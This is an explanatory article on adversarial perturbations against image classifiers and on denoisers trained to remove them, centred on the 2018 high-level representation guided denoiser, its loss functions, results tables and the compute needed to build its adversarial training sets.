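# Denoisers trained on adversarial examples as a defence for image classifiers, and the data they need

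## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of removing them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "washer" or "golden retriever". One way to protect such a classifier is to put a second network, a denoiser, in front of it to remove the change. The most direct way to train a denoiser is on pairs of clean pictures and their attacked copies. This requires attacking many pictures first, and the denoiser can learn only from the attacks used on them.

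In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a deep network mislabel it. They found such changes by searching for the one that most increased the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a different network trained on a different part of the data. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) define adversarial examples by treating the human viewer as a second classifier. A picture x* is an adversarial example of x if the machine labels the two differently, the person gives both the same label, and the distance between them, as the person perceives it, is within a fixed limit.

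Experimenters usually replace that perceptual distance with a cruder limit that they can compute, the perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, ε = 4 means that no value changes by more than 4. Some authors scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and write the same budget as 4/255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to ε = 16 or less, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

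### Why so small a change is enough

Classifiers get adversarial examples wrong far more often than pictures with random noise added, even when the noise changes the picture much more. The difference comes from the direction of the change. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why direction matters using a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results.

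Suppose the attacker raises every pixel value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. Every change then increases the sum, by a total of ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. The budget limits ε but not n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε = 4 and weights of size 0.01 the sum rises by about 6,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the sum by about 16.

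Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums, are designed to behave in nearly linear ways because that makes them easier to train. In one demonstration, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by altering its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, the type most common in image work, with random weights. They proved that for a typical input x with d values, a single step along the gradient will very probably reach an adversarial example at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest distance possible. The proof covers untrained networks of constant depth, so it does not settle what happens in trained ones, but it suggests that the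 weakness need not come from bad training.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) suggests instead that some of the perturbation may be real content from another class, though it does not rule out other causes. It averaged the perturbations that several networks produced for the same picture, which largely cancelled the noise and left recognisable shapes, including a frog. On either account, the perturbation has structure that a denoiser can learn.

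### How to build an attacked picture

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, needs one line:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the clean picture, y is its label and x* is the attacked picture. J(x, y) is the classifier's loss, which grows as the classifier gives y less probability. The gradient ∇J(x, y), taken with respect to the pixels, gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, as plus or minus one. Multiplying by ε then moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network. The label y can be the classifier's own prediction, so the attacker does not need a human label.

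Iterative FGSM repeats the move in small steps. Kurakin and his co-authors changed each pixel value by 1 at a time, recomputed the gradient at the new picture, and after every step clipped any value that had strayed more than ε from the original:

x*ₙ₊₁ = clip(x*ₙ + α · sign(∇J(x*ₙ, y)))

with α = 1 and x*₀ = x. Their rule for the number of steps gives 5 at ε = 4 and 20 at ε = 16. They compared the methods on all 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the classifier Inception v3. The single-step attack halved accuracy even at the smallest budgets and then hardly improved until ε passed 32. The repeated version did more damage at every budget below 48, with much finer perturbations.

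Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same loop, with "projection" as the general name for the clipping step. The main practical difference is that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point inside the budget rather than from the clean picture. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for five pictures from each of two datasets, and the final losses for each picture were close together. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

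None of these methods guarantees that the classifier will mislabel the image. Kurakin et al. call every output an "adversarial image" whether or not it fools the classifier, so a training set of adversarial images in this sense can include some that the classifier still labels correctly.

### Training the classifier, or training a filter

A defender can use adversarial examples in two ways. The older is adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and his colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and regenerated the examples throughout training to attack the current version of the classifier. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the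 type of noise.

Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the perturbation δ, within the budget, that increases the classifier's loss most. The outer part adjusts the classifier's weights θ to reduce that loss. The strength of the inner attack mattered a great deal. A network trained with FGSM at large budgets overfitted to the narrow set of pictures that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. A denoiser trained on one kind of attack could plausibly overfit in the same way.

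Adversarial training is slow, because each training step first requires an attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, it reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss across 186 adversarially trained models, comparing nearly all of them with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the dataset and type of attack, and was 8.5 points on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the same one, but all 30 ImageNet comparisons used the same design.

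The alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and use the adversarial examples to train a denoiser that processes images before they reach it. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes such denoisers as mimicking adversarial training in a preprocessing step. This approach suits anyone who cannot or does not want to retrain an existing classifier. Accuracy on clean images falls only to the extent that the denoiser damages them. Nobody has to collect class labels, because the denoiser is trained to reproduce the clean original of each image.

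One denoiser might also serve several classifiers. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) found that a denoiser trained with one classifier also protected another.

Adversarial training generates new attacks against the classifier as it learns, whereas a denoiser's training images typically come from attacks on a fixed classifier with no denoiser in front of it. This is a weakness because an attacker who knows about the denoiser can target the denoiser and classifier together.

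### The autoencoders of 2014

Gu and Rigazio (2014) encountered this problem in an early test of removing perturbations from MNIST digits, reported in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They attacked four small classifiers with an optimisation method that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and drove error rates to about 100%. Blurring the digits helped only partly. On the convolutional classifier, a wide blur reduced the error on attacked digits to 43.8% but raised the error on clean ones from 0.9% to 4.0%.

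They then trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it, to turn attacked digits back into the originals. They also trained it to return clean digits unchanged, so that it would do little harm when there was no attack. For comparison, they trained a denoising autoencoder on digits with random Gaussian noise instead of adversarial perturbations.

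| Classifier | Error on attacked digits, no defence | With autoencoder trained on attacks | With autoencoder trained on random noise | Distortion needed to fool the classifier alone | Distortion needed to fool autoencoder and classifier together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 99.9% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 99.9% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
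| Autoencoder-based | 99.6% | 2.7% | 11.5% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 100% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

An autoencoder trained on attacks against one classifier also worked for others. Training on attacks against the smallest network cut the convolutional network's error to 7.7%, and the highest error for any pairing was 9.2%. The noise-trained version did surprisingly well without any adversarial examples in its training data, so it is unclear how much those examples, which take more work to produce, improve the defence.

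The last two columns show what happened when Gu and Rigazio attacked the autoencoder and the classifier as one longer network. The attack succeeded with a smaller distortion than before, less than half as much for the convolutional network. They suggested that the autoencoder had blind spots of its own because it had trained without any knowledge of the classification task. The guided denoiser of 2018 later brought the classifier into the denoiser's training. Gu and Rigazio concluded that an attacker can always send the error signal back through a preprocessing step, and turned to changing how the classifier trains.

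The experiments used small networks and 28-by-28 greyscale digits, so the exact figures are weak evidence about photographs. However, the defence looked effective in one of the two kinds of test and ineffective in the other, and the same disagreement recurs throughout the later literature.

### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) sorts attackers by what they know of a defence. The paper is about detectors, which flag suspicious inputs instead of cleaning them, but the same categories apply to denoisers.

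An oblivious attacker does not know that the defence exists. Suppose a website labels photographs with a publicly available classifier and has put a denoiser in front of it without telling users. Someone who downloads the classifier, builds adversarial examples against it and uploads them is making an oblivious attack. Most of the error rates in the table above come from attacks of this type.

A transferred attack is built on one model and used against another. Kurakin and his co-authors made adversarial versions of a photograph of a washing machine, printed them, and pointed a phone's image-recognition app at the paper. They had built the attack without access to the app's model, but the app still got the label wrong. An attacker who knows what sort of denoiser is in place but cannot obtain it can train a substitute and build the attack on that.

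An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. If the attacker has copies of both the denoiser and the classifier, they can join the two and run PGD through the combined network. Gu and Rigazio did essentially this to their own autoencoders.

The same defence can have very different accuracy depending on which network the attacker uses to compute the perturbations. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the perturbations on the network itself, 64.2% when they used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they used a copy trained without adversarial examples.

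The common labels do not distinguish these cases. "White-box" ordinarily means that the attacker can see inside the model, but a system with a denoiser contains two models. Carlini and Wagner reserve the term for an attacker who knows both the classifier and the defence. Liao and colleagues used it for attacks on the classifier alone, and acknowledged in a footnote that Carlini and Wagner would call these "oblivious". *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) calls an attacker who is unaware of the defence "black-box". The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) distinguishes the cases more carefully, grading knowledge of the classifier separately from knowledge of the defence. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), Athalye and Carlini complained that many authors claim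 white-box security against an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

This confusion makes published figures hard to compare. Liao and colleagues reported that their denoiser gave 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet pictures under "white-box" attack at ε = 4. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists 62.3% at the same ε for Swin-L, an adversarially trained classifier, under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The denoiser's score is 13 points higher, but it comes from attacks on the classifier without the denoiser, whereas AutoAttack targeted the model being tested.

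## The guided denoiser of 2018 and how it is trained

Gu and Rigazio had cleaned small greyscale digits. Liao and colleagues tried to do the same for full-size photographs and met two difficulties. An autoencoder lost too much fine detail, and a denoiser that kept the detail also left enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier. They changed the network to preserve detail and changed the training loss to deal with the leftover perturbation. The new loss is low when the classifier responds to the denoised picture as it does to the clean one, even if the pixels differ. They named the design the high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD.

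The classifier they wanted to protect was a ready-trained copy of Inception v3, which labelled 76.7% of their clean ImageNet test pictures correctly.

### Predicting the perturbation and subtracting it

The denoiser takes in an attacked picture x* and outputs an estimate of the perturbation, D(x*), with one number for every pixel value. Subtracting the estimate gives the denoised picture:

x̂ = x* − D(x*)

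The network that computes D has two halves. The first passes the picture through five blocks of convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. Every block after the first starts by halving the height and width, so the grid in the fifth block has about one-sixteenth of the original height and width. At that scale the network can relate distant parts of the picture to each other, but it no longer has the exact pixel values. The second half has four blocks that each enlarge the grid, bringing it back to full size, and a last layer turns the result into the estimate.

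In an autoencoder, all information must pass through the coarse grid in the middle. Liao and colleagues added lateral connections, which carry the output of each block in the first half to the block of the same resolution in the second half. The second half can therefore use both the coarse overview and the fine detail to compute what to subtract. Researchers call a network of this shape a U-net, and had previously used it mainly to outline objects in images.

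The idea of predicting the noise came from ordinary image restoration. In *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser*, Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2016) trained a network to output the noise in a picture and found that this helped speed up training and improve the results. *Neural Residual Modeling for Scientific Data Compression under Guaranteed Error Bounds* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the noise has simpler statistics than the picture. An adversarial perturbation is also small, so a network that outputs zeros everywhere returns a picture already close to the clean one, whereas a network that redraws the picture must learn to reproduce every edge and texture before it is useful. The guided denoiser's designers also describe predicting the noise as the easier task in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest that their denoiser won.

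Recent work on Gaussian noise shows that this is true of only some networks. *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that estimate the noise and subtract it, as D does. Suppose that a picture has d values, that the noise has standard deviation σ, and that the network's first layer keeps only r independent combinations of those values. The network has no information about the noise in the other d − r directions and cannot cancel it, so the squared error is at least σ²(d − r) however good the later layers are. A network that predicts the picture avoids this problem because it does not have to cancel noise that its first layer has discarded. In one of the paper's ImageNet experiments, pictures generated by a narrow network that predicted noise scored 412 on a standard measure of distance from real pictures, against 9.1 for the same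 design predicting the picture.

The formula does not carry over directly to adversarial perturbations, which are much smaller than the noise in those experiments and far from random. It does suggest that the two changes Liao and colleagues made to the autoencoder depend on each other. A network can only subtract a fine-grained perturbation if it has a route for fine-grained information, which the lateral connections provide.

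### Lower pixel error without better accuracy

They first trained the U-net with the obvious loss, the total absolute difference between the clean picture and the denoised one:

L = ||x − x̂||

The pixel-guided denoiser was tested on 10,000 clean pictures and on two sets of attacked copies. One set was made with FGSM against Inception v3, and the other with four steps of iterative FGSM against Inception v3 and two other classifiers together. The accuracies below are averages over the two attacks.

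| In front of Inception v3 | Pixel error, clean | Pixel error, ε = 4 | Pixel error, ε = 16 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, ε = 4 | Accuracy, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.0177 | 0.0437 | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 0.0359 | 0.0360 | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-net (pixel-guided denoiser) | 0.0150 | 0.0140 | 0.0164 | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |

At ε = 16 the U-net removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. Although the autoencoder had more than twice the U-net's pixel error, it gave far better accuracy on attacked pictures. At ε = 4 its output was further from the clean picture than the attacked picture was, yet accuracy rose from 14.5% to 51.4%. Its narrow middle probably discarded much of the perturbation along with the detail, which would also explain why it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 18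 points.

The U-net did better against attacks built on Inception v4, a classifier that was not used to train it. It raised accuracy on these attacks from 41.0% to 55.7% at ε = 16. These perturbations were less well matched to Inception v3, so partly removing them had more effect.

The weighted-sum classifier from the previous section shows why a large reduction in pixel error can have so little effect. A denoiser that removed three quarters of the perturbation evenly across the picture would cut the shift in the sum from about 6,000 to about 1,500. That is still far more than random noise causes, because the remaining perturbation, though small, points in the direction the attacker chose.

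### How the remainder grows inside the classifier

Liao and colleagues followed the remainder through Inception v3 layer by layer. They wrote f_l(x) for the list of values that layer l computes from picture x, and measured how far a perturbed picture x_p shifts that list, relative to its size:

E_l = ||f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)|| / ||f_l(x)||

If E_l is 0.1, the perturbation has changed the layer's values by a tenth of their total size. They calculated E_l for attacked pictures, for the same pictures after the pixel-guided denoiser, and for pictures with Gaussian noise. After denoising, E_l was low at the pixels but rose from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to the value for attacked pictures without denoising and far above the value for Gaussian noise. They called this error amplification. The curves are averages over only 30 pictures, all from one attack at ε = 16.

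Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They trained a U-net and a related network, FusionNet, with a pixel loss on attacked pictures from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and placed each before five classifiers. They generated all the attacks using another classifier, ResNet-18. Against the stronger of their two iterative attacks, the U-net cut the mean squared pixel error from 4.22 to 1.54. Accuracy rose from between 32% and 41%, depending on the classifier, to between 49% and 71%. The pictures came from the classifiers' own training data, and every classifier scored above 99% on them without an attack, so the denoiser left a large part of the damage in place. Even so, the paper's description of the improvement as marginal seems harsh for gains of 16 to 30 points.

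They also compared each classifier's responses to clean and denoised pictures. In all five classifiers, the distance between the two responses stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped at the final layer. In three of them, the denoisers hardly reduced the final distance. For the stronger attacks, the denoisers reduced it by 20% to 30% in ResNet V2-50, which also gained the most accuracy. Replacing the final layer of one classifier with a convolutional layer made little difference, so the type of layer does not seem to be the cause. Unlike E_l, their distance does not account for the size of the clean response, so some of the jump may only reflect larger responses at the final layer.

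Liao and colleagues described the change in a classifier's values as building up steadily through the layers, while Yoon and colleagues described a sudden increase. Later measurements on undefended classifiers are closer to Yoon and colleagues' description. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much this change grows from one layer to the next, across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. Growth exceeded the normal range somewhere in the network for 88% of attacked pictures, against 4% of pictures with harmless alterations. On average, a single step between layers accounted for 70% of the total growth.

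In either case, the pixel loss measures error before it grows through the classifier's layers, so it gives equal weight to a leftover perturbation that will change the classifier's answer and one that will disappear in the next layer.

### The guided loss

Liao and colleagues therefore moved the comparison to the far end of the classifier. They ran both the clean picture and the denoised picture through Inception v3 and used the difference between the responses as the loss:

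L = ||f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)||

The guided denoiser has two versions, which differ in the classifier layer they use for comparison. The feature-guided version compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which hold more information about the picture. The logit-guided version compares the logits, the scores the classifier computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. Neither version needs labelled pictures, because the classifier's response to the clean picture serves as the target. If the classifier mislabels the clean picture, the denoiser learns to reproduce the mistake.

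A third version, guided by class labels, drops the comparison with the clean picture. Its loss is the classifier's ordinary classification loss on the denoised picture, J(x̂, y), where y is the true label. This trains the denoiser directly for correct classification, but it requires labelled images. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) still uses this method to fine-tune a purifier, though with attacks aimed at the purifier and classifier together.

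One training step of the logit-guided version goes as follows.

1. The training program picks a batch of 60 attacked pictures and their clean originals. The attacked pictures come from a stock of 210,000 that Liao and colleagues made in advance with FGSM and iterative FGSM.
2. The denoiser computes D(x*) for each attacked picture and subtracts it to give x̂.
3. Inception v3 processes x̂ and the clean picture x separately, with the same weights, and produces two sets of logits.
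4. The program adds up the absolute differences between the two sets. This is the loss.
5. It works backwards from the loss through Inception v3 to the denoised picture, and from there into the denoiser, to find how each of the denoiser's weights affected the loss.
6. It adjusts the denoiser's weights to reduce the loss. The weights of Inception v3 stay as they were, and so do the attacked pictures.

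The fifth step gives the denoiser information that the pixel loss cannot. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the denoiser's weights w is a product of three factors:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂f_l · ∂f_l/∂x̂ · ∂x̂/∂w

The middle factor describes how strongly the classifier's response depends on each pixel value of the denoised picture. An FGSM attacker uses the same kind of sensitivity to decide which way to push each pixel, while the guided denoiser uses it to learn which leftover changes matter. With the pixel loss, this factor is missing, so the classifier has no influence on training.

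The fixed weights also explain why training took little computation. Liao and colleagues trained the denoiser on the 210,000 attacked pictures 20 to 30 times over, or at most 6.3 million picture presentations. They compared this with a copy of Inception v3 that had gone through 1.2 million pictures about 200 times in ensemble adversarial training, where some of the adversarial examples come from other classifiers. The comparison somewhat overstates the denoiser's advantage, because it leaves out the computation used to train the ordinary Inception v3 that guides it.

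### What the guided denoisers achieved

The main results put the three guided versions beside the pixel-guided denoiser and the adversarially trained classifier.

| Defence | Clean | Attacks built on Inception v3, ε = 4 | Attacks built on Inception v3, ε = 16 | Attacks built on Inception v4, ε = 4 | Attacks built on Inception v4, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
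| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided denoiser | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Label-guided denoiser | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

The logit-guided denoiser raised accuracy from 14.5% to 75.2% at ε = 4 and from 14.4% to 69.2% at ε = 16, and reduced accuracy on clean images by only half a point. It uses the same network as the pixel-guided denoiser, so the 55-point gap between them at either ε comes from the loss function. The perturbation remaining at the classifier's top layer, measured by E_l, was now close to that caused by Gaussian noise.

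All of these attacks were oblivious. When Athalye and Carlini attacked the denoiser and classifier together in 2018, accuracy fell to 0%.

The logit-guided denoiser's accuracy varied even among oblivious attacks, which the averages don't show. At ε = 16 it scored 74.2% against single-step FGSM and 64.1% against the four-step attack. Liao and colleagues also tested attacks built on five classifiers at once, none of them the ordinary Inception v3. Against the single-step version at ε = 16, the denoiser scored 70.5% and ensemble adversarial training scored 50.2%. Against the eight-step version at the same budget, they scored 59.4% and 59.3%. Liao and colleagues concluded that the denoiser was better by a large margin, but it had no real advantage against the eight-step attack, the most damaging one in that test.

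Liao and colleagues considered the differences among the three guided versions insignificant and adopted the logit-guided one as the best balance between accuracy on clean and attacked pictures. The label-guided version's four-point lead at ε = 16 is too large to come from the choice of test pictures, though they report only one result for each version. Oddly, the label-guided version also classified attacked pictures at ε = 4 more accurately than clean ones, by 75.8% to 74.9%. One possible reason is that a gradient attack starts from a label, so the perturbation carries traces of that label, and a denoiser trained on labels could learn to use them. Liao and colleagues mention this kind of leak as a known problem with FGSM when the attacker uses the true label.

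Liao and colleagues entered the design in a competition held at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence, with perturbation budgets between 4 and 16. The attackers could not see the defences. The entry used four classifiers, each with its own feature-guided denoiser, and averaged their logits. It came first among 107 defences, scoring 95.3% against 92.4% for the runner-up.

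The organisers also scored each defence against the single attack that hurt it most. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports that the winning entry scored 11.8% by this measure, while the highest score was 53.6%, from the defence that had finished 24th. So at least one submitted program defeated the guided denoisers almost completely without access to them. This had little effect on the ranking, which was based on an average over all the attacks, many of them weak.

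Better evidence for the guided loss comes from work that did not use adversarial training pictures. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues trained denoisers to remove Gaussian noise from pictures before a fixed classifier sees them. They did this to use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size changes the majority answer. They compared a pixel loss with a loss that passes through the classifier and uses the classifier's own prediction as the label. The classifier-based loss did best and the pixel loss did relatively poorly, according to the summary in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021). The advantage of guidance therefore does not depend on the noise being adversarial.

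### A denoiser that adds noise

Liao and colleagues found that pictures processed by the logit-guided denoiser contained more pixel noise than the attack had added. Inception v3 could nevertheless label these pictures correctly, although the adversarial versions had fooled it.

To see what the denoiser was doing, they plotted the perturbation it predicted for each pixel value against the true perturbation, x* − x, and fitted a straight line with slope k. Perfect denoising would put every point on a line with k = 1. If the prediction is k times the true perturbation plus some scatter, then subtracting it leaves

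x̂ − x = (1 − k)(x* − x) − scatter

The pixel-guided denoiser had a slope k well below 1, so part of the attack stayed in the picture. The logit-guided denoiser had a slope above 1 and a lot of scatter. When k is greater than 1, the first term changes sign, so the denoiser removes the attack but leaves a change in the opposite direction.

Liao and colleagues concluded that the guided denoiser removes some of the adversarial perturbation and adds a perturbation of its own that makes the image easier to classify correctly. They described it as an anti-adversarial transformer. As they expected from this explanation, it also helped other classifiers and worked on unfamiliar classes of image.

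If the low slope were the pixel-guided denoiser's only fault, a stronger correction would fix it. To test this, the researchers subtracted the predicted perturbation twice, x̂ = x* − 2D(x*), which brought the slope close to 1.

| Defence | Clean | Attacks built on Inception v3, ε = 4 | Attacks built on Inception v3, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Pixel-guided denoiser, correction doubled | 73.7% | 40.7% | 50.8% |
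| Logit-guided denoiser | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |

Doubling the pixel-guided denoiser's corrections closed about two thirds of the gap to the logit-guided denoiser at ε = 16, but less than two fifths of it at ε = 4. It also doubled the denoiser's mistakes, which lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 points. At ε = 4 those mistakes are large compared with the perturbation. The pixel-guided denoiser changed clean pictures by 0.0150 on average, while the attack changed them by only 0.0177. Corrections that are too small therefore explain a good part of the pixel-guided denoiser's failure, and the rest must come from which changes it makes.

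The test is weaker evidence on whether the guided denoiser's extra noise helps, and much of that noise could be merely harmless. The logit loss compares 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class, while the picture has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so many different pictures would give the same loss. The loss does not penalise changes that the classifier ignores. The slope above 1 is better evidence for a helpful counter-perturbation than the total amount of noise, because it shows that the denoiser overshoots in the direction opposite to the attack.

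In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021), Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues put a layer in front of a classifier that computes a perturbation in the opposite direction to an attacker's and adds it to every input. The layer needs no training. They reported that it made classifiers considerably more robust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without reducing clean accuracy.

A defence can also move pictures away from their originals for other reasons. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, examined purifiers based on diffusion models, image generators that remove noise in many small steps. On CIFAR-10 pictures attacked at ε = 8, one such purifier increased the average distance to the clean picture from 1.08 to 3.64. Liu and Wei traced part of the protection to the purifier's randomness, which makes attacks harder to compute, and part to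 its pulling similar pictures closer together. With the randomness held fixed, pictures scattered around the same original had a typical distance of 1.00 from their common centre before purification and 0.24 after it, so the purifier had removed most of the differences that an attacker could exploit.

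## Building the 210,000-image training sets

Liao and colleagues trained their denoisers on adversarial images, each paired with its clean original. They built one training set for their ImageNet experiments and another for the NIPS competition. Each contains 210,000 images, but the competition set was made from half as many originals and took several times as much computation.

The TSAIL team ran the attacks before training began. Its published code, *Guided-Denoise*, has a script that runs the chosen attacks on a folder of clean pictures and saves the results, and a separate program that trains the denoiser on them.

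### Seven attacks on 30,000 photographs

For the ImageNet experiments, the team took 30 images from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet's training set. They attacked every image in seven ways, using FGSM and iterative FGSM against three pretrained classifiers: Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and a 50-layer ResNet. For each attacked copy, they drew ε at random from the integers from 1 to 16, so the denoiser trained on both weak and strong perturbations.

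The compute needed to build such a training set is easiest to measure in gradient evaluations, each of which is a forward and a backward pass of one image through one classifier. An eight-step attack on three classifiers together needs one evaluation per classifier at every step, or 24 per image.

| Attack | Classifiers attacked | Gradient evaluations per original |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Inception v3 | 1 |
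| FGSM | Inception ResNet v2 | 1 |
| FGSM | ResNet-50 | 1 |
| FGSM | All three together | 3 |
| Iterative FGSM, 2 steps | All three together | 6 |
| Iterative FGSM, 4 steps | All three together | 12 |
| Iterative FGSM, 8 steps | All three together | 24 |
| Total | | 48 |

For 30,000 original images, that makes 1.44 million evaluations. The validation and test images, which the team attacked in similar ways, add about 0.84 million.

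The eight-step attack takes half of the computation needed to build the training corpus, and eight steps is not many. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* gives 40 as an example of a small number of steps for an iterative attack. Using 40 steps instead of eight would triple the computation for the whole corpus, to 144 evaluations per original image.

Generating the adversarial images took less computation than training on them. Training processed between 4.2 and 6.3 million images, counting repeats, and each one required a full gradient calculation through both Inception v3 and the denoiser. The team could also reuse the stored images for the pixel-guided denoiser and all three guided versions. Generating new attacks on every pass through the data, as adversarial training does, would have multiplied the 1.44 million evaluations by 20 to 30.

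### Fourteen settings for the competition

Liao and colleagues built the competition corpus from 15,000 original images, with another 5,000 for validation. They processed each image in 14 ways and fixed ε at 16, the largest value the competition allowed.

Two of the 14 settings were not attacks. One left the picture unchanged, and the other randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 16. Only 180,000 of the 210,000 pictures in the corpus were therefore attacked. The unchanged pictures probably helped the denoiser learn to leave clean inputs alone. The ImageNet corpus had no unchanged pictures, but some of its perturbations were as small as ε = 1.

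Most of the attacks targeted seven or eight classifiers at once, four of which had some form of adversarial training. Competitors could not see the defences they were attacking, and an adversarial example that fools many classifiers is more likely to fool an unknown one, so the team had good reason to expect attacks of this type.

Three of the settings can stop early. The program first runs an attack with few steps and checks whether the result fools all eight classifiers. If it does not, the program starts again from the clean picture and runs a stronger attack, up to 20 steps. The longest sequence uses attacks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 20 steps. It takes 8 evaluations if the first attack succeeds and 280 if the program has to run all five.

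| Setting | Classifiers attacked | Gradient evaluations per original |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged picture | None | 0 |
| Random noise | None | 0 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 |
| FGSM | 3 | 3 |
| Iterative FGSM, 2 steps | 7 | 14 |
| Iterative FGSM, 4 steps | 7 | 28 |
| Iterative FGSM, 8 steps | 7 | 56 |
| Iterative FGSM, 2 steps | 8 | 16 |
| Iterative FGSM, 8 steps | 8 | 64 |
| 4 steps of shrinking size | 8 | 32 |
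| 4 shrinking steps, then 20 steps if needed | 8 | 32 to 192 |
| 3 shrinking steps, then 4, then 20 if needed | 8 | 24 to 216 |
| 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and 20 if needed | 8 | 8 to 280 |
| Total | | 280 to 904 |

The whole corpus therefore took between 4.2 and 13.6 million evaluations, roughly three to nine times as many as the ImageNet corpus. The true figure is unlikely to be near the bottom of the range, because a single FGSM step would have had to fool all eight classifiers almost every time, including the four with adversarial training. The count leaves out the forward passes that checked whether each attack had worked.

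### What the competition score measured

The winning entry used four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Two of them, an Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2, came from ensemble adversarial training. The other two, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101, were ordinary networks.

In an experiment with two classifiers, giving each its own denoiser worked slightly better than sharing one. Liao and colleagues attacked Inception v3 at ε = 16 and averaged its logits with those of its adversarially trained counterpart. Accuracy was 30.0% with no denoiser, 71.3% with a shared denoiser, and 73.4% with separate ones.

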